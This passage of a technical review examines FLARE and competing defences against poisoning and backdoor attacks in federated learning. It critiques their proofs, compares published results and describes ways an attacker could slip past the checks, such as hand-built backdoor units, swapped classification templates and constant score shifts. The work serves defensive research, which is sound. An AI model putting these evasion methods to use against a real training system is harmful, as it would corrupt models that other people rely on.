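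Wang and colleagues support their choice of layer with two propositions about the classification layer. For each class k, this layer has a weight vector ω_k, which they call the class's template. The layer takes the inner product of each template with the representation r, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

By Proposition 1, class k gets a higher probability than class l when

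‖r − ω_l‖² − ‖r − ω_k‖² > ‖ω_l‖² − ‖ω_k‖²

The proof expands the squares. Since ‖r − ω_k‖² = ‖r‖² − 2 r·ω_k + ‖ω_k‖², and ‖r‖² is the same for every class, comparing distances amounts to comparing the inner products r·ω_k. If all templates have the same length, the right-hand side is zero and the network chooses the class with the nearest template.

From this, Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the representations of one class form a cluster around its template. The proposition is compatible with such clusters but doesn't imply them, because multiplying r by a large number leaves the order of the inner products unchanged. The network still predicts the same class, even though r is now far from every template. The evidence for clusters therefore comes from the plots of trained networks, where they appear.

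Proposition 2 concerns two representations r_1 and r_2 and the probability vectors q_1 and q_2 that the network computes from them:

‖q_1 − q_2‖ ≤ ‖Ω‖ ‖r_1 − r_2‖

Here Ω is the matrix of all templates, and ‖Ω‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Wang and colleagues give the proof only in the conference version. The scores depend linearly on the representation, so the distance between two vectors of scores is at most ‖Ω‖ ‖r_1 − r_2‖, and the softmax function never increases that distance.

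The inequality is correct, but it limits how far the probabilities can differ for a given difference in representations. FLARE needs a guarantee that a poisoned model's representations differ from honest ones on clean probes. The inequality guarantees this when the poisoned model's probabilities are very different from an honest model's, but a backdoored model is designed to avoid such differences on clean inputs. If the two models give the same probabilities on the probes, the left-hand side is zero, and the inequality holds for any difference in representations, including none.

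No general guarantee of the kind FLARE needs is possible, because an attacker can construct a backdoor that leaves clean representations unchanged. If an early layer has a spare unit, the attacker can set it to output zero unless the trigger is present, and connect it so that any nonzero output pushes the network towards the attacker's label. On clean inputs, all later values then stay the same. Attackers usually train their backdoors instead of building them by hand, and training may alter clean representations. Experiments are needed to show whether it does so reliably.

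The proof also uses the same matrix Ω for both representations, so it applies to one model with two inputs. FLARE compares two models on the same input, and each has its own classification layer. The corresponding bound has an extra term:

‖q_1 − q_2‖ ≤ ‖Ω_1‖ ‖r_1 − r_2‖ + ‖Ω_1 − Ω_2‖ ‖r_2‖

Wang and colleagues argue that the two matrices should be very similar because all clients start from the same model and train only briefly. This argument is reasonable for honest clients, but a malicious client can send any matrix.

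FLARE's comparison of client models doesn't depend on their classification layers, so it can miss an attack confined to that layer. An attacker could train honestly and then swap the templates of two classes in the classification layer. Its representations would be exactly those of an honest client on every input, so it would receive an honest client's trust score even though its model confuses the two classes. The attacker could also enlarge the change to make up for a low aggregation weight without affecting its score. In the Fashion-MNIST network, the classification layer holds about 1,300 of 3.4 million parameters.

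A backdoor confined to this layer would be harder to make, because the earlier layers must already respond to the trigger, as they might if it were an ordinary visual feature such as stripes. Wang and colleagues don't report testing attacks on the classification layer alone. A server could guard against such attacks by also comparing that layer's parameters.

### Why the hidden layers are comparable

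When FLARE computes the kernel scores, it subtracts one model's representation from another's, entry by entry. This makes sense only if each position corresponds to the same feature in both vectors, but two networks can produce identical outputs even when the positions don't match.

Suppose a network has three hidden units that output 3, 0 and 1 for some probe input. Reordering the units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, can change this hidden vector to 0, 1 and 3. The network still gives the same final answer on every input, but the new hidden vector is √14, about 3.7, away from the original. A layer with 128 units has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders, and nothing in training pushes networks with different random starts toward the same one. FLARE could therefore give no votes to an honest model whose units are in a different order.

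In federated learning, all clients start each round from the same global model, so their units begin in the same order. The units should keep their roles if local training doesn't change the model too much. Wang and colleagues describe local training as only several steps, but on Fashion-MNIST each client goes through its 6,000 images five times in batches of 64, or about 470 steps per round. The honest clients' representations still form tight clusters, which indicates that the models stayed aligned. With much longer local training, this would have to be checked again.

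The requirement adds little to what federated averaging needs, because averaging also combines the parameters of units in the same position. However, it excludes systems in which clients use different network architectures. Comparing class probabilities would avoid this problem because the order of the classes is fixed, but class probabilities can conceal differences between confident models.

Some networks also lack a suitable penultimate layer. One is YOLOv5, which locates and labels objects in pictures, so Wang and colleagues instead compare the outputs of the last layer in the part of the network that extracts image features. Neither proposition applies to that layer, because several more layers follow it.

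### Probes and computing time

The server needs a probe set, which is a few clean inputs that resemble the clients' data. Wang and colleagues suggest getting them from one or more trusted clients. The comparison works without labels, but the initial training needs them. In the journal version, the authors call the need for a probe set a limitation and propose looking for suitable public data in future work.

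In each round, FLARE runs n models on the probes and compares n(n − 1)/2 pairs of models. Wang and colleagues measured a computing time of 3.2 seconds per round for 10 clients and 28.3 seconds for 50. This fivefold increase in clients raised the number of pairs 27-fold, from 45 to 1,225, but the computing time only about ninefold. The time grew more slowly than n² because running the models, which takes time proportional to n, still made up a large part of the total.

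If all the running time came from processing individual clients and comparing pairs, the measurements would imply about 0.26 seconds per client and 0.012 seconds per pair. A round with 1,000 clients would then take nearly two hours, and one with 10,000 clients about a week, with almost all of that time spent on pairs. Better code could probably remove most of it. Comparing 10,000 clients with ten probes each requires about five billion kernel scores on vectors of 128 numbers, which a graphics card can compute in seconds.

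Storage could be a more lasting problem. With plain averaging, the server can add each update to a running total and delete it. With FLARE, the server can't set any weight until it has all the distances, so it must keep every update until the last client has reported. For the Fashion-MNIST network, 10,000 updates would take about 135 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per parameter.

### Access to individual models

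FLARE also needs to read every client's model, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) present a secure aggregation protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* and use a phone keyboard's next-word model to explain the danger of revealing individual updates. Such a model commonly has parameters that change only if the user has typed a particular word, so anyone who sees which parameters changed can list the words the user typed. The authors note that the server needs only the sum of the updates to average them.

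In the simplest version of their protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks random. For example, suppose the limit is 100 and three clients hold the values 10, 20 and 30. The first and second clients agree on 47, the first and third on 81, and the second and third on 15. In each pair, the client named first adds the number. The first client sends 10 + 47 + 81 = 138, which wraps to 38. The second sends 20 − 47 + 15 = −12, which wraps to 88, and the third sends 30 − 81 − 15 = −66, which wraps to 34. The three masked values add up to 160, which wraps to 60, the correct sum.

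Real clients do this for every parameter. The full protocol also lets the server remove the leftover masks when clients drop out, as long as no more than a third do. With about a thousand clients and a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a protocol is secure even against a malicious server.

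Even if a server that learns only the sum of the updates knew the right trust scores, it would have to ask the clients to scale their own updates before masking them, and a malicious client could refuse. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol and that the server may try to learn their secrets, whereas FLARE gives the server full access to every model and treats the clients as the threat.

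Researchers have recently tried to combine privacy with resistance to malicious clients. *CQSA* (2026) proposes a form of secure aggregation with clusters of clients. *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) combines existing robust aggregation rules with a scheme for computing on encoded data. *PRoVeFL* (2026), *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) and *DSFL* (2025) have the same two aims. *DSFL* uses two servers and secure aggregation within groups.

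FLARE is probably harder to adapt to encrypted parameters than a rule such as Krum, which needs only the distances between updates. FLARE has to run a whole neural network for each client, which takes a lot of computation under encryption. Alternatively, the server could run FLARE on secure hardware, in a protected part of a processor where the program can read the models but the server's operator cannot.

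Group-based aggregation would allow a cruder version of FLARE. If the server learns the sum of each group's updates, it can compute the group's average model, run it on the probes, and compare groups instead of clients. Wang and colleagues did not test this, and it would weaken the honest majority, because a group is honest only if all its members are. With random groups of five, 59% of groups are free of attackers if 10% of clients are malicious, but only 33% are if 20% of clients are malicious. With groups of two, most groups would be free of attackers until about 29% of clients were malicious, but summing only two updates gives each client much less privacy.

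## Rival ways to judge an update

FLARE requires probe data, an honest majority and the time to run every client's model. Each rival defence avoids at least one of these requirements, usually by making a different assumption about the clients or by giving the server something it can trust.

### Comparing the parameters

Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan need no data. The server compares the updates δ_1, …, δ_n as lists of numbers, so these rules are fairly simple and work for any kind of model. Unlike FLARE, they also have proofs that hold whatever the attackers send, as long as the honest clients meet certain conditions.

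Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, assumes that at most f of the n clients are malicious. The server gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

score(i) = Σ ‖δ_i − δ_j‖², over the n − f − 2 updates δ_j nearest to δ_i

It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. A common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

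The proof requires n > 2f + 2 and honest updates that are independent draws from one distribution. Let g be the mean of that distribution and s the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest update from g. If ηs < ‖g‖, the update that Krum picks points on average less than 90 degrees away from g. The factor η depends only on the numbers of clients and attackers:

η² = 2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))

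For ten clients, η is 4.8 with one attacker and 9.1 with three, so the distance between honest updates and g must be less than about a fifth of g's length with one attacker, or a ninth with three. Clients with different kinds of data will rarely be that close. Late in training, g shrinks towards zero while the differences between clients remain, so the condition eventually fails even for similar clients.

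For each parameter, the median takes the middle of the n client values, and the trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest and averages the rest. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, both results lie between the smallest and the largest honest value. Yin and colleagues proved in 2018 that with IID data, the error due to attackers is proportional to their share of the clients and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples each client holds.

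Even when the median stays within the range of honest values, it can move a parameter the wrong way. Suppose three honest clients send −1, 2 and 3 for some parameter and two attackers each send −100. The median is −1, although the honest average is about 1.3. The median can also discard what honest clients contribute. If three of them send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each coordinate is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

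Bulyan, which El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed in 2018, repairs a weakness of Krum in high dimensions. Suppose honest updates typically differ by 0.001 in each of a million parameters, which puts them 1 apart. An attacker who sends the average honest update is only about 0.7 away from each of them. It can then change a single parameter by 0.7, some 700 times the honest variation, before its distance reaches 1. Bulyan limits this in two steps:

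1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it averages the n − 4f selected values that are closest to their median.

The extra protection requires n ≥ 4f + 3. With ten clients, Bulyan tolerates one attacker, Krum three and the median four.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedReview*, tested three of these rules, Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, with and without an attack. Without an attack, the median and trimmed mean lowered accuracy only slightly, but Multi-Krum reached only 55.0% on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, against 62.5% for plain averaging. In the attack, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and sent the average update multiplied by −5. On CIFAR-10, all three rules then ended between 10% and 11.3%, about the level of random guessing.

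The rules' guarantees apply to a single round, which may explain part of this. The server drew ten clients at random each round. With 20 malicious clients in 100, half or more of the ten are malicious in about 2.5% of rounds, or two or three of the experiment's 100 rounds. One such round can ruin a model if nothing limits the size of the updates.

### Judging against a trusted reference

FLTrust, proposed by Cao and colleagues in 2021, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset. In every round the server trains the global model on it and obtains its own update, δ_0. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and δ_0, or zero if the cosine is negative:

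t_i = max(0, cos(δ_i, δ_0))

The server shrinks or stretches every update to the length of δ_0 and averages them with these scores as weights:

θ ← θ + Σ t_i (‖δ_0‖ / ‖δ_i‖) δ_i / Σ t_i

An attacker therefore gains nothing by enlarging an update. The combined update is never longer than δ_0 and never points away from it, no matter how many clients are malicious.

A majority rule judges what is normal from the clients' updates, so attackers who outnumber the honest clients set the standard. A trusted direction comes from the server, so attackers cannot change it by outnumbering the honest clients. They can still outweigh them within the half of all directions that FLTrust allows. If nine attackers each have a cosine of 0.1 with δ_0 and one honest client has a cosine of 0.6, the attackers hold 0.9 / 1.5 = 60% of the weight, and their updates push the model almost at right angles to δ_0.

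Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different group from FLARE's developers, found in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* that FLTrust tolerated up to 90% malicious clients under two attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Under one of these attacks, most of the other rules they tested failed once 30% of clients were malicious.

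FLTrust did little to stop backdoors in the tests reported in *FedMID* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024). Its 100 root examples came from the training data, so its reference was as representative as a server could get. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor still succeeded on 43% of the chosen inputs, against 51% with plain averaging. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of pictures, the rate was 96% with either method. This is probably because a backdoored client also trains on the ordinary task, so much of its update points in the trusted direction.

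The root data must resemble the clients' data, and a server may have too little of it. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the shortage with synthetic data. The server holds 1% of the original training data and generates another 4% from a statistical model that copies the distribution of each column and the correlations between columns. The server then multiplies each update's FLTrust cosine score by a fairness factor, exp(−τF). Here F is the gap between two groups of people in how often the model correctly gives a positive prediction, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The server averages all updates whose combined score exceeds a threshold.

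In a test on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, some attackers altered the recorded race of the people in their data while others damaged the model's accuracy. GuardFed kept the fairness gap at 0.048 with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 0.197 and 63.4% for FLTrust. However, GuardFed's published averaging formula omits FLTrust's rescaling of updates. A hugely enlarged update in an acceptable direction could pass both of GuardFed's checks, because cosine similarity ignores an update's length and a ruined model that gives everyone the same prediction has a fairness gap of zero.

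A trusted reference can also describe behaviour. Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, assume a clean public dataset that covers every class and use it as follows:

1. The server trains a reference model on one part of the public data.
2. It runs this model on the same examples and records, for each one, the input, the values in the last convolutional layer and the probability given to the correct class.
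3. It trains an auditor on these records. The auditor is a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region where normal records lie and flags anything outside it.
4. In each round, it runs every client's model on the rest of the public data and computes the share of records that the auditor flags.
5. It discards clients whose share exceeds h_test + |h_test − h_train|, where h_train and h_test are the shares flagged for the reference model itself on the two parts of the data.

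The server never compares clients with one another, so it does not need most of them to be honest. This also means that its computation, unlike FLARE's, grows only linearly with the number of clients.

In a heartbeat-classification task with a threshold of 25%, the auditor flagged between 9.7% and 22.1% of honest clients' records and between 47.7% and 100% of the attacker's. In a task that involved recognising human activities from motion sensors, with a threshold of 30%, it flagged less than 24% of honest clients' records and at least 81% of the attacker's. The server caught every attack and rejected no honest client, but the experiments had only three clients, one of them malicious.

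The attacker scrambled or swapped labels, added noise, or corrupted the parameters, but never planted a backdoor with a trigger. The lowest score, 47.7%, came from swapping the labels of two heartbeat classes, and an attack that leaves ordinary inputs alone would probably score much lower. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold lets small amounts of poison through and that the method is unsuitable where new classes keep appearing, as with rare diseases. The threshold also rises with the gap between h_test and h_train, so it is more lenient when the auditor generalises poorly.

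The auditor depends on the alignment of hidden units even more than FLARE does, because it compares local models with a reference model that may have started from different random parameters. The paper cites research on stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. Stitching normally uses a small trained layer at the join, which can correct for differences in unit order, so successful stitching doesn't show that the units match position by position. The honest clients' low scores suggest that the match was good enough in these experiments.

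*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies on trusted clients instead of trusted data, and assumes the server knows that at least two clients are honest. The server reduces all updates to the two directions in which they vary most and groups those that are close together, using a distance between two of the trusted clients to decide what counts as close. It presumes that the group nearest the trusted clients is honest. A small generator network then adds artificial points around the edge of this group so that honest updates slightly further out can join it. The server discards the artificial points before averaging.

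This keeps more of the unusual honest clients than a fixed cut-off would, and it tolerates a majority of attackers. Its weakness is that it reduces updates to two directions, so an attacker whose update differs from honest ones only in the other directions looks honest. The same trusted clients could supply FLARE with probe data, as the FLARE paper suggests, so the two methods start from similar resources.

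### Noise in place of probe data

Like FLARE, FedMID compares how models behave, but it needs no real inputs. The server feeds every local model the same random-noise images, with each pixel value drawn from a standard normal distribution.

Noise images push a network's hidden values into unusual ranges. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale hidden values using the averages and spreads recorded during training. FedMID uses the averages and spreads of the noise images instead, which brings the hidden values back to a normal range. This correction isn't possible in networks without such layers.

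For each layer, the server computes the distance between the hidden vectors of every two noise images, which gives a table of distances:

D_i[k, l] = ‖z_k − z_l‖

Here z_k is the vector that client i's model produces for image k. The difference between two clients at that layer is the average of |D_i[k, l] − D_j[k, l]| over all pairs of images. A client's anomaly score is the median of its differences from all clients, so a few colluding attackers can't lower it much. The server rescales each layer's scores to the range 0 to 1, averages them over the layers and turns the result into weights.

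FedMID always gives full weight to clients in the better half and none to the worst client, even if no client is malicious. Most clients in between also get a weight of 0 or 1. FedMID therefore avoids concentrating the weight on a few honest clients, which FLARE tends to do.

Tables of distances solve the alignment problem, because reordering a layer's units leaves every distance unchanged. Unlike MMD, they also keep track of which input produced which vector. But they discard other information. In the earlier example, the models that output (0, 1, 2), (0.2, 1.2, 2.2), (2, 3, 4) and (2, 1, 0) all have the same table, with distances of 1, 1 and 2, and only the constant model's table is different.

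Ignoring a shift is reasonable in a hidden layer, since the next layer can cancel it, but it creates a serious weakness in the output layer. Han and colleagues include that layer's class scores to catch attacks that alter only the last layer. However, an attacker could train honestly and then add a large constant to the score of one class. That score would shift by the same amount for every input, so the distances would not change and the client would still look honest. The attacker could choose any constant, including one large enough to make the averaged model predict that class for every input. None of the attacks in the paper took this form. A cap on the size of updates would limit the damage.

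The experiments used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and selected ten per round. The backdoor attack used a 5 × 5 pixel patch as its trigger. In the untargeted attack, the malicious clients trained on random labels. The table gives the results as percentages. FedCPA, an earlier defence by some of the same researchers, compares which parameters matter most in each update.

| Defence | Accuracy, untargeted attack, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, TinyImageNet |
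|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.8 | 50.9 | 96.1 |
| Median | 59.8 | 70.6 | 96.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 71.4 | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 72.8 | 40.4 | 19.0 |
| FLTrust | 65.6 | 43.4 | 96.3 |
| FedCPA | 74.9 | 18.5 | 0.7 |
| FedMID | 74.8 | 11.8 | 0.6 |

FedMID most clearly beats the standard parameter rules and FLTrust. FedCPA, which never runs the models, matches FedMID in two of the three columns. The backdoor hardly worked against any method on SVHN, a set of house-number digits, where the attack success rate was 22.0% for plain averaging and 20.9% for FedMID. The rates also varied widely for some methods. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 25 points for plain averaging and 1.8 for FedMID.

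When clients' data differed more, the attack success rate against FedMID rose to 22.0%, still the lowest of the methods compared. Increasing the number of noise images from 100 to 1,000 only lowered the rate from 11.9% to 11.6%. None of the eleven baselines compares outputs, so the results don't show whether FedMID's noise works better or worse than FLARE's real probes.

A separate experiment by Han and colleagues supports the premise the two methods share. They trained five copies of a network from the same starting parameters on the same CIFAR-10 images, in a different random order for each copy. The copies' parameters drifted steadily apart, but their tables of distances on real test images stayed about as similar as before. Honest clients' parameters can therefore move apart without a matching change in behaviour.

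### Review by other clients

The clients already hold the real data that the server lacks. FedReview asks those not training in a round to judge the updates of those who are:

1. The server sends the round's local models to a random set of reviewers, as many as there are updates.
2. Each reviewer computes every model's loss, its average error, on the reviewer's own training data and ranks the models.
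3. It counts how many losses exceed the median by more than a set margin and reports this count and the ranking.
4. The server takes the median count, c. Each reviewer's c worst models get one vote each, and the server discards the c models with the most votes.

The margin in step 3 is the median distance of the losses from their own median. Half of the losses lie within this margin by definition, so if the losses are spread evenly on both sides, about a quarter exceed the median by more than the margin even when every client is honest. With ten updates, the server would then discard two or three in every round. Without an attack, FedReview still reached 87.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as plain averaging. Under the attack that reduced the parameter rules to chance accuracy, it reached 84.6%.

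The method still needs an honest majority, in this case among the reviewers. Zheng and colleagues calculate that with 20% malicious clients and ten reviewers, malicious reviewers outnumber honest ones less than 1% of the time. With 100 clients, the probability is about 0.4% per round, or about one in three that it happens at least once in 100 rounds.

FedReview was tested only against untargeted attacks, which raise the loss on ordinary data. A backdoor with an artificial trigger barely changes that loss, because no honest reviewer's images contain the trigger. FedReview may work better against semantic backdoors, since some reviewers may have images that naturally contain the trigger, such as pictures of striped clothing.

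Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, designed an earlier review scheme for such backdoors. Their reviewers report for each class whether the model classifies it correctly, and the server lowers the weight of updates that receive many complaints. Because reviewers can answer only yes or no, a malicious one can't submit an extreme number. The scheme assumes that several clients hold data for every class.

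Review exposes clients' models to more parties than FLARE does, because it sends them to other clients. It also takes bandwidth, about 450 megabytes per reviewer for ten copies of ResNet-18, the network used for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues reduce both problems by averaging several updates into one model before sending it out. This would suit a server that only learns sums over groups of clients, although a complaint would then count against the whole group.

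### MMD on reconstructed data

Wang and colleagues propose AdaAggRL, a defence that uses reinforcement learning to aggregate updates and applies MMD to images that the server reconstructs from each client's update. They assume that an honest client's data stays much the same from round to round, while the images reconstructed from a malicious client's updates change erratically.

For each client, the server starts with 16 random images and adjusts them in 30 steps so that training on them would move the model in the same direction as the client's update. A ready-made image network turns the adjusted images into feature vectors. The server then uses MMD to compare the client's current features with its earlier ones, and each of these sets with the average over all clients. As a fourth measure, it records how well the reconstruction matched the update.

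A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error in a simulation, chooses how to weight the four numbers and where to set the cut-off. Clients below the cut-off get no weight, and those that fall below it repeatedly get less weight in later rounds. The program's reward is the fall in the global model's loss, so the server needs some way to estimate that loss even though the method requires no root dataset.

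The comparison with a client's own history doesn't depend on what other clients do, so honest clients with unusual data are more likely to pass. But history alone is not enough. Wang and colleagues observed that a malicious client's reconstructed images can be consistently abnormal, and their defence did worse without comparisons with other clients.

When 20 of the 100 clients were malicious, AdaAggRL reached about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each of four attacks. FLTrust ranged from 58% to 73%. Krum reached 70% to 73% under three of the attacks but fell to 9% under the fourth, in which the attacker used reinforcement learning. All four attacks aimed to lower accuracy, so these results don't show whether AdaAggRL can detect a backdoor.

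Reconstructing training images from updates is a known attack on clients' privacy. According to the paper, the server doesn't need accurate pictures, and 30 steps produce rough ones. But a defence that works better with better reconstructions conflicts with the reason for using federated learning. Raza and colleagues describe a similar method, FedInv, which reconstructs a dataset from each client's update and removes clients whose data are unusually far from the others'. It measures this with the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

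### Distances between class probabilities

A server can also compare the models' final probabilities. *XMAM* does this by giving every local model the same artificial matrix as input and clustering the softmax outputs. Li and colleagues describe FairGuard, which clusters clients by their results on randomly generated data. In their tests on COMPAS, FairGuard's accuracy fell to 52%, close to guessing, under an attack on accuracy.

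In federated distillation, clients send predictions on shared public inputs instead of parameters, so probabilities are all the server has. A natural measure for two predictions p and q on the same input is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The sums run over the classes. The result is zero for identical predictions and at most ln 2, about 0.69. For the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 0.37.

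Averaging the divergence over the probes compares the two models' predictions on each input. It would also reveal attacks on the classification layer, which do not appear in FLARE's hidden vectors. But it barely registers differences between confident models. For the two in the earlier example, whose scores for the correct class led by 10 and 20 points, the average divergence is about 0.00002.

### Requirements and assumptions

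| Approach | What the server needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE | A few real probe inputs | Honest majority; similar hidden vectors among honest clients |
| Krum, median, trimmed mean | An estimate of the number of attackers, except for the median | Honest majority; similar parameters among honest clients |
| Bulyan | An estimate of the number of attackers | Fewer than a quarter malicious; similar parameters |
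| FLTrust, GuardFed | Clean root data | Honest updates point in the server's direction |
| Raza and colleagues | Clean public data for every class | Honest models behave like the reference model |
| EnCAgg | At least two clients known to be honest | Attackers stand out in two directions |
| FedMID | Noise images | Honest majority; poisoning shows on noise |
| FedReview | Clients willing to review | Honest majority of reviewers; poisoning raises the loss |
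| AdaAggRL | Reconstructed images and a training simulation | Honest clients' data stays stable over time |

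## Whether poisoning shows on clean probe inputs

A backdoored model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, and FLARE's probes almost certainly don't contain the trigger. FLARE can therefore detect a backdoor only if planting it also changes how the model represents clean inputs. Ordinary training tends to cause such changes, but an attacker can train the model to undo them.

### How a backdoor can disturb clean inputs

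All inputs to a neural network pass through the same weights. Suppose an attacker stamps a patch onto a picture of a shirt and trains the model to classify it as a bag. The picture contains both the patch and the shirt, so training adjusts weights that respond to either. This also changes the hidden-layer values for pictures of shirts without the patch.

For example, suppose one unit in the last hidden layer receives three feature values, each multiplied by a weight. A clean shirt has the values (3, 4, 0), and the patch turns them into (3, 4, 5). The attacker wants to raise the unit's value on the poisoned picture by 10. A step of plain gradient training changes each weight in proportion to the feature value it multiplies, so the weights change by (0.6, 0.8, 1.0). This raises the unit's value on the poisoned picture by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 1.0 × 5 = 10, and also raises it on the clean shirt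 by 5.

In general, if h* holds the feature values of the poisoned picture and h those of a probe, then

shift on the probe / shift on the poisoned picture = (h · h*) / (h* · h*)

These feature values are never negative in the three image-classification networks that Wang and colleagues used, so the shift is zero only if the probe and the poisoned picture share no active features.

The attacker also trains on clean pictures with correct labels, which can remove the side effect. A weight change of (0, 0, 2) still moves the output for the poisoned picture by 10 but leaves the output for the clean shirt unchanged. Training may not remove the side effect completely, because it corrects only changes that raise the error on clean pictures. If a shirt's correct class leads by 20 points, that lead can fall to 10 while the error rises by less than 0.0001.

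Keeping the parameter change small can make poisoning more visible on clean inputs. The change (0, 0, 2) has a length of 2, while (0.6, 0.8, 1.0) has a length of 1.41 and is the shortest change that achieves the attacker's goal. An attacker who penalises large parameter changes therefore has a reason to prefer the second, even though it affects clean shirts. This may partly explain why poisoned models in FLARE's tests had unusual hidden vectors even though their parameters were close to the honest ones.

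The server will miss a backdoor if the probes share few features with the poisoned inputs, if the attacker's clean training removes the side effect, or if the side effect is no larger than the ordinary differences between honest models.

### FLARE's backdoor tests

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with ten clients. The clients held equal shares of the data, and all of them took part in each of the 20 rounds. The server had ten clean probes from one class. The results are averages over three runs.

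In the backdoor tests, a single malicious client kept its update close to the average honest update. One version of the attack targets Krum and the other targets the coordinate-wise median. The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for semantic backdoors, which need no artificial trigger.

| Rule targeted, dataset | Averaging | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | Bulyan | FLTrust | FLARE |
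|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Fashion-MNIST | 8.3 | 98.3 | 45.0 | 43.3 | 71.6 | 40.0 | 0 |
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | 26.7 | 100 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 65.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Krum, tissue images | 41.6 | 86.7 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 56.7 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Median, Fashion-MNIST | 58.3 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 68.3 | 85.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median, CIFAR-10 | 56.7 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 53.3 | 88.3 | 20.3 | 0 |
| Median, tissue images | 91.7 | 51.6 | 78.3 | 75.0 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 0 |

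FLARE is the only method with an attack success rate of zero in all six settings. The last row is the most informative, because the backdoor nearly always worked there against plain averaging. We learn much less about FLARE from the first row, where plain averaging already held the attack to 8.3%. Krum can select a malicious update and use it alone, whereas averaging across ten clients gives that update a tenth of the weight, and this dilution was almost enough to stop the attack.

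A separate Fashion-MNIST experiment used the Krum-targeted attack with 10 to 80 clients, a tenth of them malicious. FLARE again kept the attack's success rate close to zero, but the rate without a defence was above 80%. Wang and colleagues don't explain why this differs from the 8.3% in the table. They may have used a backdoor with an artificial trigger. If the higher figure is right for the attack they ran, this experiment is better evidence for FLARE than the table's first row.

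The success rates are probably based on few trials. All but three of the rates in the table are multiples of one sixtieth, up to rounding, which would fit 20 test inputs in each of three runs. If these were 60 independent trials, a measured rate of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Inputs tested on the same model are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger. This does not undermine the comparison with Krum, but it matters to a hospital that wants to know whether a backdoor works 1% of the time or never.

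For trojan backdoors, Wang and colleagues report the global model's confidence in the attacker's label instead of a success rate. Under FLARE, this confidence was close to zero in the final round on all three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST it stayed low and steady throughout training.

A low attack success rate under FLARE could result from how it counts votes and concentrates weight on a few clients, rather than from the hidden vectors exposing the attacker. Published comparisons test FLARE against other complete defences, which also differ in voting and weighting, so they don't separate the two explanations. An experiment could do so by keeping FLARE's voting and weighting but measuring the distance between parameters instead of hidden vectors.

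The plots of hidden vectors are more direct evidence. The poisoned models' vectors are separate from the honest models' on all three datasets, although plots that reduce 128 dimensions to two can't show how large the separation is.

These results make it likely that backdoors of this kind change the model's outputs on clean inputs. The networks were small and the clients' data were similar, which probably made the change easier to detect.

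### Untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack is easier to see on clean probes because it is meant to change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Wang and colleagues tested two such attacks, each with three malicious clients out of ten.

In the attack on Krum, all three malicious clients send the same model, θ − λs, where s contains +1 for each parameter that would increase without an attack and −1 for each that would decrease. The attackers choose the largest λ at which Krum still selects their model. In the attack on the trimmed mean, they set each parameter near the end of the honest clients' range that is opposite to the honest direction. No single value looks extreme, but together they move the model in the wrong direction.

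The table gives the accuracy of the final global model in percent.

| Rule targeted, dataset | Averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Bulyan | FLTrust | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Fashion-MNIST | 59.2 | 6.9 | 89.7 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 90.9 |
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | 62.4 | 10.4 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 66.4 | 66.5 |
| Krum, tissue images | 69.0 | 12.3 | 66.4 | 69.8 | 11.6 | 76.4 |
| Trimmed mean, Fashion-MNIST | 87.1 | 87.9 | 61.1 | 89.5 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
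| Trimmed mean, CIFAR-10 | 58.8 | 53.4 | 49.2 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 67.5 |
| Trimmed mean, tissue images | 18.0 | 70.8 | 22.3 | 74.1 | 10.9 | 77.5 |

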